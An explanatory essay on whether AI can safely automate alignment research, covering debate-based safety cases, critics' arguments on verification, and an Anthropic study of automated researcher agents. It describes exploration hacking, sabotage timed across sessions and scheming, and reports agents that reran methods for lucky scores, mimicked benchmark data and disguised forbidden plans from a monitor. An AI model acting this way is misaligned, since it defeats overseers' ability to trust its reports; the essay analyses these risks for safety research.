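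Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it could show that the ignorance was justified. If the honest answer in this debate is that nobody knows, that answer would stop the laboratory from trusting the probe too much, but it wouldn't settle whether to fund the agenda. The debate does suggest a useful experiment, which is to tell a current model about the probe and reward it for evading detection. It would be a serious problem for the agenda if the probe failed, and even if it succeeded, there would still be some doubt about whether it would work on the successor.

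### The 2025 safety case sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed plan for using debate on AIs that do research. It sets out what a developer would have to show to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

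The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI for research, including alignment research. The main danger considered is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in a paper. One copy of the AI advises the developers but can't run code. Another works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The developers don't ask either copy questions that involve value judgements.

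The developers train the AI by debate and keep training it this way while they use it, so that its answers and actions remain subject to debate. They also train a checker to debate whether the finished paper is true. They repeat this debate several times and use the paper only if it passes every time.

The developers then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play well, so that neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
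2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a fixed limit while the AI is in use.
4. An AI with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might know a decisive counterargument but never use it because it doesn't want people to learn of it. If its opponent is a copy of the same model, both may withhold the counterargument, and the lie goes unchallenged. Developers could test for this by continuing to train one debater while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that it had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

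For the second claim, the developers compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of each line. The procedure would be far too long to run in practice, but they assume that it would give mostly true answers and that a debate along a single line would usually reach the same ones. The comparison fails if debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can locate. Buhl and colleagues chose debate rules meant to prevent this, but only when small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims don't change the answer. When such changes do affect the answer, the debate gives none, which is safe but makes debate useless if it happens often.

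The developers must also show that human judges are good enough. In the online version of the sketch, UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts. The developers could run trial debates on mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well on these may do badly on questions that nobody can check. People may also share biases they don't know about.

Continued training is supposed to secure the third claim. The fourth depends on low stakes, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. The average session then has one bad action, and a session with ten is extremely unlikely if bad actions occur at random. But over 100 sessions the AI would take about 100 bad actions. If it could choose when to take them, it could fit ten into each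 of ten sessions and behave perfectly in the rest. UK AISI acknowledges in its research agenda that the worst case would be an advanced AI that controls when its errors occur. Resetting the data centre makes coordination between sessions harder, but copies of one model might make the same choice without communicating.

An AI might also do damage without giving any wrong answers. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes a model whose answers all look good and are reasonable, but which keeps steering people away from a promising line of research. Debating each answer separately might never reveal this.

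These problems matter most for the overall safety assessment, where the stakes aren't low. Buhl and colleagues hoped to extend the sketch to such cases, but the current version mainly supports using debate to train a research AI whose individual mistakes do little harm.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases in general because AI researchers often write them to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. This applies less to the debate sketch, which covers both training and use. The sketch's bigger problem is missing evidence. Buhl and colleagues concluded that it could not yet support a strong argument that an AI is safe. They hoped better techniques would change this but weren't confident that the gaps could be filled. Li and colleagues' 2026 rules strengthen the theory behind the second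 claim but still take the human judge's answers as given.

### Crowd workers and string theory

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that debate can make up for a large gap in understanding. He imagines a giant team of average crowd workers trying to evaluate new string theory research. He wouldn't expect them to succeed even if they divided the work into small parts and listened to AIs debate it.

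Irving and colleagues had considered a similar case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater has to name the first mistake, and the other defends that step until they reach a simple inference. The judge may not know what a "left adjoint" is, but if both debaters agree that the object is a left adjoint and that left adjoints are unique, she can conclude that the object is unique, because she can follow the rules without understanding the terms. A crowd worker might check a line of algebra in the string theory paper this way, but he couldn't tell whether an approximation was reasonable or the result was worth having. Irving and colleagues conceded that much human reasoning uses concepts nobody can reduce to rules.

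Carlsmith himself replies that the first goal is much more modest, because an alignment MVP only has to match the best human researchers. Experts in the field would judge its work, which he thinks is substantially easier than judging strongly superhuman research. The judge in the debate about probes is much closer to such an expert than to a crowd worker, since she can read the experiments and understand most objections. This is a good answer for the first research AIs, as long as the field can agree on who its experts are, but it doesn't cover their successors. Carlsmith acknowledges that human string theorists judging superhuman research might be in the same position as the crowd workers.

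### Truthful answers and alignment

Some people argue that if debate makes an AI truthful, it solves alignment, because we could then ask the AI what it ought to do. Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, calls this a motte and bailey in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), meaning an argument that wins support with a modest claim and then treats a much bolder one as established. The modest claim is that debate can lead to conclusions a dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. The bolder claim, which doesn't follow from it, is that debate can tell an AI what its user really wants.

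Michael describes two gaps. The specification gap is between what someone asks for and what they want. A third party judging the AI's work may not know what that person wants, and making the user the judge doesn't solve this at scale, because users want different things and no single model of a judge can represent them all. The idealisation gap is between what people think they want and what they would want after careful reflection. Nobody can ask a person's ideal self to judge a debate, and an AI might manipulate the actual person into wanting something worse.

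In its research agenda, UK AISI describes honesty as a likely requirement for safe superintelligence and a useful first step, but doesn't claim that it is enough. People could ask an honest AI whether a plan might cause harm, and have it work on the rest of alignment without fear of sabotage. This is a reasonable reply when judging whether a research result is sound, because questions such as whether two files contain the same conversations don't depend on what anybody wants. The reply is weaker for safety assessments, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Buhl and colleagues excluded such value judgements from their sketch.

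UK AISI also concedes that an AI doing research could be honest but wrong. Debate can help when one debater finds a mistake that the other has missed. If both are copies of a model that has misunderstood the problem, neither will be able to point out the mistake.

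## The case that judging conceptual alignment work is as hard as doing it

A judge who has misunderstood a problem may reject the right objection when a debater raises it. Some critics think that nearly everyone who tries to judge conceptual alignment work has misunderstood the problem in this way, and that they can only correct this by learning to do the work themselves. The main critics are John Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. They made many of their arguments in blog posts and comments, where Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, often argued against them.

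### Problems chosen for being easy to check

Leike's most rigorous example of judging being easier than producing was the class NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The example therefore doesn't show that checking is easier than solving when solutions are hard to check, and Leike needs the claim to hold for those problems too.

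Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts, so checking a solution is in general impossible.

Several people replied that an overseer doesn't need a method that works on every possible program. She only has to judge the one in front of her, and if she can't tell whether it halts, she can ask for a simpler one. She can also ask for evidence. One participant gave the example of a number made by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to check how it was made, which is very hard. But if whoever made the number provides the two primes, anyone can check it with one multiplication.

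Leike's rule of discarding alignment research that people can't judge applies an idea that software companies already use. It is hard to tell whether raw web code is harmless, so most websites don't let visitors post it. They instead accept a simpler formatting language in which visitors can't write anything dangerous.

Wentworth answered that sending back unclear work is not much protection against an adversary, who will look for flawed work that the overseer wrongly thinks is clear. If a program seems to her to obviously halt, she won't send it back, even if it never halts. His main opponent replied that somebody else could then show her the trick. The case for debate rests on the same reasoning, that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but the flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it.

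The opponent looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious. He found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm even after someone explains it. Wentworth said people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. His opponent replied that people can settle the matter in software by carrying out the attack.

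As indirect evidence, Wentworth said that juries are unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't verify a flaw in one lawyer's case when the other lawyer points it out. Another participant wasn't convinced, because a jury that understood both lawyers could still reach a bad verdict if the court explained the criteria badly or the jurors ignored them.

The contest is better evidence than the juries, but it concerns code that anyone can run. In the debate about probes, nobody can run a similar test of the critic's objection that a more capable model might learn to hide its deception. Safety claims are also usually claims that something is absent, such as a backdoor or a hidden message in a plan, and confirming flaws, however many, doesn't show that none are left.

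Complexity theory can't settle the dispute, because it applies to problems with an exact criterion of success, and nobody can write one down for most practical questions. Wentworth's example is choosing the fridge that best serves his long-term values. Even a formal proof that one fridge is best wouldn't help him, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to check the proof's assumptions.

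### Selecting proposals that fool the reviewer

Leike proposed his plan in *Alignment MVP* (2022). In the online discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that if developers select proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also select proposals that fool the reviewer. He concluded that when Goodhart's law is the main problem, judging proposals is no easier than producing them.

Christiano replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, and the same is often true in physics and computer science, even without formal statements. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and searching for clever arguments doesn't help much. Alignment seemed to him to be somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

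Wentworth thought the pattern arose because people can judge work reliably in fields that have robust definitions of what they study. For example, any number that satisfies the definition of a prime is prime. Alignment researchers have no comparable definition of deception or of human values, so a proposal can pass every test they know and still miss what they meant. Christiano didn't accept this explanation. He argued that in mathematics, computer science and physics, even these definitions are much easier to recognise as good than to find. Turing's definition of computation supports Christiano's view, since nobody had found it before the 1930s but most logicians accepted it soon after Turing published it.

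Wentworth also made a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, a given reviewer would accept some as good alignment proposals. Actually being good is a further complicated condition, and in a very large space each such condition exponentially shrinks the number of documents left. Almost all the documents that convince the reviewer should therefore be bad.

Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and 2^100 of them are correct. An AI that picked a promising text at random would pick a correct one about once in 10^30 attempts. The participant guessed that 2^150 texts might still convince Christiano after he had thought about each for five years, which would improve the odds only to about one in 10^15.

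Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to human authors, since most of the persuasive texts a person could write are also wrong. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own reasoning and show it to others, and that faking a whole line of thought is harder for a human than faking a conclusion. An AI may think so differently from people that faking an explanation is easier for it than giving a true one they could follow.

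In Wentworth's argument, the reviewer's skill hardly matters until she is almost perfect. Christiano thought this was obviously wrong. He said that how well people can evaluate alignment arguments "absolutely determines" whether delegating is easier than doing the work. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, which they did not resolve.

Christiano is right about how the probabilities work. Among the proposals a reviewer accepts,

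sound / unsound = (sound / unsound among all proposals written) × (acceptance rate for sound ones / acceptance rate for unsound ones).

The share of accepted proposals that are sound depends on how often the AI writes a sound one, which depends on its training, and on how well the reviewer separates sound from unsound. If one proposal in ten is sound, and she accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others, half of those she accepts are sound. The number of possible documents doesn't appear in this calculation. A counting argument that ignores the AI's training gives very little information about how often its proposals are sound or how well the reviewer judges them.

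But the acceptance rates can change once the AI learns from her verdicts. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why it matters how a developer uses a test, with an example in which the developer tries ideas for training an AI at random and discards every model that fails. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many models the developer has to discard. If the developer instead trains on the reviewer's verdicts, the AI can learn which unsound proposals she accepts. Suppose her acceptance rate for those rises from 10% to 80% in the example above. Then only one in nine of the proposals she accepts is sound, even though she judges ordinary work as well as before.

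Wentworth's conclusion therefore describes what training could lead to, and it doesn't follow from the number of bad proposals somebody could write. A developer can reduce the danger by using some reviewers only to filter finished work and never training on their verdicts.

### Buyers who don't understand what they are buying

Wentworth thinks most of his disagreements with Christiano come down to how easy it is to check other people's work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the things in his house, such as the keyboard, desk and fridge. He believes that if he researched one at random, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed screen can cause a sore neck. He moves his head to see the screen without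 thinking, and by the time his neck hurts, the cause is no longer obvious.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) makes the same argument about intellectual work. It begins with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The clients don't know enough to see that this is impossible, and an expert could easily satisfy them with something that doesn't meet their needs. Wentworth thinks people who outsource alignment research to an AI would be in the same position.

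Jonathan Paulson objected that this proves too much, because people successfully delegate work they couldn't do themselves all the time. Apple's Tim Cook couldn't have designed the iPhone, and neither could any other single person. Wentworth replied that when delegation succeeds, it is usually because the buyer could have done any one piece of the work, the product is standardised enough for other experts to catch mistakes, or the buyer only needs to keep up appearances. As an example of the second, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done basically any single piece of the iPhone. He didn't think Boeing had anyone like that, so he expected its planes to be far from optimal. Still, the planes fly, which suggests that delegation can work well enough without such a person.

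Another participant pointed out that a buyer often needs to judge only the final result. President Kennedy didn't have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV of France had plenty of money and status to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Developers can test empirical alignment research, much as doctors can test a modern vaccine in a trial, but with conceptual research they are closer to Louis XV's position.

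The same participant suggested that people could have an AI propose methods of checking alignment work and then check those methods. Wentworth compared this to the client in the sketch hiring someone to find out how to judge lines, when she can't judge that person's answer either. He thought she would do better to draw some lines herself. This objection applies to debate if the debaters only tell the judge how to weigh the evidence, but not if they lead her to a fact she can check, such as whether two files contain the same conversations.

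Other critics of the 2024 post, including Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that Wentworth had answered a different claim. Shah and Christiano hold that checking is easier than making. Wentworth's examples of household goods show only that checking isn't easy. An unnoticed fault in a fridge would be evidence against Shah and Christiano's claim only if building a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing the fault. One commenter added that he can tell whether a water bottle leaks but has no idea how to make one.

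This reply is correct, and Wentworth changed the argument when he answered a similar objection. He said that people can't safely leave alignment to AI if their survival depends on a single property of an AI system that they can't verify, even if most other properties are easy to check. His candidates for such a property were whether the system deceives people strategically, whether it builds another AI, and whether it applies concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new situations as people would.

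Wentworth's opponent replied that strategic deception covers many different behaviours and that people can detect some of them, which gives them evidence about the rest. They could also study the simpler kinds to learn about the more complicated ones. A third participant guessed what chance each would give a developer of avoiding all deceptive AIs by rejecting the ones it catches. He put Wentworth's figure below 5% and the opponent's above 30%. At either figure, rejecting the AIs that people catch would be a poor basis for a safety assessment, even though catching a deceptive AI may be much easier than building an honest one.

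Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied much as Leike had. He said that if people couldn't recognise a good idea, human research would fail too, so this would be no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answered that people who want to delegate the problem usually haven't tried very hard to understand it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said this wasn't true of him. He wanted people to do alignment research now, partly so that they would be better prepared to automate it, and he expected alignment researchers to be central to automating it.

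Karnofsky and Wentworth agreed that people judge conceptual alignment work better if they have done some of it. Karnofsky added that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would have a reasonable chance of succeeding with help from many AIs of roughly human ability. He acknowledged that this could fail if the later research needed skills that today's best researchers lack, because they couldn't assess it.

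### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first alignment researchers, claims that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. If so, an AI that produced thousands of proposals would be little help. One of his premises in *AGI Ruin* is that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Engineers in most fields learned to judge designs by seeing many fail. Alignment researchers can study failures in weak systems, but in Yudkowsky's view they won't survive to study the first failure in a really dangerous one.

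He also rejects the obvious ways to check an AI's work. People can't judge a plan by its consequences, because the world is too complicated for them to trace the plan's effects. Watching how the AI behaves won't reveal something it wants to hide. And he doesn't think any output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world.

Hidden motives cause the same difficulty in business. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post gave the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that looked like an excellent investment to professional investors, on evidence that kept improving, until it collapsed in 2022.

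Yudkowsky's last point is an argument against asking an AI for one complete solution. Under Leike's plan, AI would instead produce a series of smaller results, each of which helps align a slightly better AI. People might be able to check each result even if they could never check a complete solution. But at some point the developer still has to decide whether the next system is safe, and if Yudkowsky is right about the first dangerous try, nobody will have practiced making that decision.

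Christiano also disputed Yudkowsky's view, as he understood it, that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would already be trying to kill people. He thought Yudkowsky had never really explained this view, and suspected it came from expecting AI to improve itself explosively before it was good at other research. Christiano expected self-improvement to become critical at about the time AIs overtook people at AI research, and gave roughly even odds that this would happen before AIs made progress on alignment. He added that Yudkowsky had once argued that getting an AI to understand human language was very hard, which language models have since shown to be wrong. That error is a reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI, but it has little bearing on whether people can recognise a good alignment proposal.

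### Problems without a known method of checking

Dai thinks philosophy is a better comparison for alignment than cryptography, which he considers easier. A mathematician can check a proof and an engineer can test a bridge, but philosophers have no agreed procedure for checking whether an answer is right, and they can't fully explain how they recognise a good argument. Dai regards our ignorance of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them, as a safety problem, because developers can't train an AI to do philosophy well if they can't say what doing it well means.

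Some alignment questions, such as what a person would want after careful reflection, are clearly philosophical. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai's list of neglected problems, includes the need for AIs that help with safety research to be competent at philosophy. An AI without that competence could give wrong answers while trying its best. Dai hopes that future AI advisers will understand the problems on his list even if people don't, but people would first have to find out whether those advisers are good at philosophy.

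A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued that capability research may always be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure an AI's capability by the revenue it earns, and later perhaps by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces. They can also try again after a failed attempt. Alignment has no such measure, and a failure may not leave a chance to try again.

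Christiano replied to Dai in the 2022 discussion that people recognise good abstract arguments against a formal theory more easily than they come up with them. The history of philosophy partly supports him. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers soon accepted the counterexamples, although nobody had previously persuaded the profession that the theory was false. But they still haven't agreed on a replacement. People who have no method of confirming a philosophical answer can sometimes recognise a refutation, which is what a debate critic offers. They may not be able to tell whether an answer that has survived every objection so far is true.

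Dai raised another difficulty in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI until someone had solved it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the AI even if no one has solved it. Dai concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

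A judge's overall safety assessment can be wrong because she doesn't know about some of the problems. Suppose a system has ten serious problems and the judge knows about seven. The developer shows her good evidence that it has solved all seven, and she approves the system. She may have judged all the evidence correctly and still missed three serious problems. Debate could help if the critic raised one of those three, and Dai would count that as real progress. But the judge also has to see why the new problem is serious, which is difficult if it lies in a blind spot she shares with most of her colleagues.

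Other people doubted that decision-makers would stop even for a problem they understood. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". He also suspected that many problems are obscure because they don't matter much, in which case Dai's advice would draw researchers away from urgent work. Dai mentioned a counterargument, which he traced to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve legible problems first, such as aligning current models, to gain the knowledge and skills for the less legible ones.

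### Equally hard, or too unreliable

The critics sometimes argue that judging conceptual alignment work is as hard as doing it, and sometimes make the weaker claim that judging is easier but people get it wrong too often. The two claims are easy to confuse, as an exchange about Wentworth's halting example shows. Wentworth said that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem carried the death penalty. His opponent replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either if including an error carried the same penalty. Wentworth had shown that reviewers are too unreliable for very high stakes, and the reply showed that this doesn't make reviewing as hard as writing.

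Dai's argument about philosophy is the best support for the strong thesis. If nobody knows how to check an answer, the judge may have to think the problem through herself, which is most of the work of solving it. But Gettier's paper shows that an expert can confirm some objections she would never have thought of. The halting example shows that judging is sometimes no easier than producing, but it doesn't show that this is true of conceptual alignment research.

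The other arguments support the weaker thesis. Training on a reviewer's verdicts can raise the share of bad proposals she accepts without making good ones easier to write. Household goods have faults that buyers miss, but most buyers would do far worse making the goods themselves. One undetected kind of deception, or one problem nobody thought of, is enough to make a safety assessment wrong. And if Yudkowsky is right that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world, they may be even less able to produce one.

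Christiano took the weaker thesis seriously in the 2022 discussion, warning that overseeing alignment work might be very hard because people can't easily tell what counts as progress. Wentworth thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong about how easy checking is, but still saw a significant chance that people could hand most alignment work to AI.

Debate would save little work if the strong thesis were true, because a judge would need to be able to do the research before she could follow the debate. If only the weaker thesis is true, debate is useful whenever it leads her to accept fewer bad proposals for each good one. The weaker thesis has much better support, and it is reason enough not to approve a dangerous system merely because a human judge found the case for it convincing.

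## The case for automating testable research first

Joe Carlsmith shares many of the critics' doubts about how well people judge conceptual research, but he thinks people can judge experiments well enough to hand much of the experimental work to AI.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" domains, they mainly check whether a measurement has improved. A standard example is how well a language model predicts the next word. Much work on making AI more capable has a measure like this, and so does some alignment work. For example, a researcher can count how often a model flatters users or cheats on a programming task, then try to lower that number.

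In normal science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and which experiment to run next. These questions are fuzzier, but biologists and physicists have often come to agree on the answers. Carlsmith thinks this is because experiments keep producing new data that any theory has to fit, and because people are fairly good at checking mathematics. He thinks a lot of alignment research is like this. For example, in 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Other researchers can repeat the training, vary it and test rival explanations. They can also work faster than biologists, because their experiments run on computers.

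Conceptual research is research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. His examples from alignment include Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about the problem, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan and the 2018 paper that proposed debate. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good but agree much less on which conclusions are true.

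Carlsmith classifies research by whether it can be tested, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

### Judging the work and judging where it came from

A reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. She can also look at the authors' reputation and the peer review, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements combine the two. For example, a detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but that is only good evidence if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, and a superintelligence could have.

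A reviewer can use process-focused evaluation to learn how often an AI writes sound proposals. This matters because if the AI rarely writes a sound one, most of the proposals the reviewer accepts will be unsound, even if the reviewer judges 90% of proposals correctly.

One way to predict how an AI will do on problems people can't check is to study how its behaviour generalises. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do well on level 3. They can also look inside the AI for signs that it is trying to deceive them.

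Some critics object that nobody can safely test the most important question, whether a superintelligence would take over the world given a real opportunity. Carlsmith replies that he can be confident, before handing an acquaintance a butcher's knife, that the man won't stab him with it. This is a good reply to the claim that people can never predict behaviour in untested situations. But he can be confident only because he has no reason to think the acquaintance has been behaving well in order to get the knife.

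Carlsmith uses "scheming" for an AI that deliberately misleads people as part of a plan to gain power. Such an AI could do well on level 2 because it knows that people can check its work there. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do alignment research won't be schemers, but he still wants developers to work on detecting scheming. If developers had to use scheming AIs anyway, they would depend heavily on checking the work itself. He is more hopeful about this approach for experiments than for conceptual research, but he calls the whole idea scary.

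### Using experiments to improve judgement

In Carlsmith's argument, developers first automate empirical alignment research at the level of the best human experts. They then have the AIs do a huge amount of this research to test and improve the ways people judge conceptual work, including debate, studies of generalisation and tools for looking inside models.

He expects companies to put a lot of effort into the first step for commercial reasons, since an AI that games its tests is also a problem for capability research and for anyone who wants AI to help cure cancer. But companies may automate sciences such as biology too late to help, when their AIs are already much more powerful and more likely to scheme.

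The second step needs questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judges don't. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the AI's help. He doubts that crowd workers could judge string theory even with debate, but these physicists would start with much more relevant knowledge. This would be a good test of whether a method can make up for missing expertise, but a weaker test for conceptual alignment research, because mathematics can settle many disputes in string theory.

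In another of his tests, researchers write philosophical arguments that contain subtle, deliberate mistakes, find people who miss them, and see whether scalable oversight helps those people do better. Leike proposed a similar test with planted flaws. Both tests have the same weakness, since researchers can only plant mistakes they already understand.

For futurism, developers can test forecasts against events that have already happened. They can ask an AI about events after its training data ends or, at much greater cost, train an AI only on data from before a certain date. Human judges may remember what happened, so a test of debate might have to use AI judges. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, AI judges were worse than people at correcting their mistakes through debate, and they would be a poor substitute if that remains true.

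Carlsmith also suggests building a simulated civilisation. AIs would predict what would happen in it, or argue about which policies would work, and the experimenters would run the simulation to find out. They could make the questions very hard and still learn the correct answers. However, a forecasting method that works in a simple artificial world may not work in the real one.

A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for judging a safety case. Even if it passes, it may still fail on one, so somebody has to make a conceptual argument that the test questions were similar enough to the safety case. The best researchers in the field could spend months on this one argument, which they couldn't do for each of thousands of AI proposals. But a mistake in it would affect every judgement that relied on the method.

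### Whether an alignment MVP needs conceptual advances

The plan would be circular if people needed an AI's help with conceptual research before they could build that AI. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they don't. He thinks an alignment MVP mainly requires a lot more empirical research of the kind people already do, and may not require any major advance that they can't test. Similarly, he says, developers may not need to make much progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics.

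He makes an exception for the MVP's safety case, which has to combine many different results into one estimate of risk. He thinks this work is partly conceptual but hopes people can do most of it themselves. He also expects that getting the rest of the way to a safe superintelligence will require important conceptual work.

A commenter on the essay disagreed about the MVP, but suspected that he was imagining a more capable one than Carlsmith was. He worried that the argument might shift work between the periods before and after the MVP, since a modest MVP is easier to build but leaves more for people to do. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume an MVP good enough to take over the research entirely without changing his analysis much. That assumption does make the safety case harder, because if people no longer check the research, the safety case has to show that the AI will do it well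 without them. The conceptual part of the assessment therefore grows.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence for the first step is an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In it, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (in this case, giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Researchers could already measure all ten.

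Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the earlier results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agent repeated this cycle until progress stopped or 48 hours had passed. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of stronger models.

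The agents worked on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

A method that raised a result from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one of the three benchmarks scored zero overall, even if it did well on the other two.

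For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of the audits, in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes details that weaken these results somewhat. The unseen benchmark for power seeking was a set of new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for. The trained models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study rejected methods that damaged a model's abilities, but its check could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so agents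 weren't penalised for smaller ones.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 that they had tried and scored. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also made that method look better than it was. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on the model's abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result could have changed the method and tried again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

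For the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. If they tried 150 methods in 48 hours, they had tested about 27 by then. The best of a handful of untested human ideas was thus roughly as good as the best of those 27. This suggests that the agents won mainly because they got so much feedback, which they can't get in conceptual research.

Feedback was also cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Not counting the chips, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for eight hours.

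Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents all got guidance from reading the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach that people had already published.

### Cheating, and the two titles

Another monitor checked 1,601 attempts for cheating and flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model (some attempts did more than one). None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reports.

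The actual rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring or report only its best runs. So the study shows that developers can catch careless cheating on tasks with a score, but it provides little evidence about deliberate sabotage.

The blog version's title says that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower claim is more accurate, because the agents had nothing to optimise until somebody described a failure and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to the hard-to-supervise research discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

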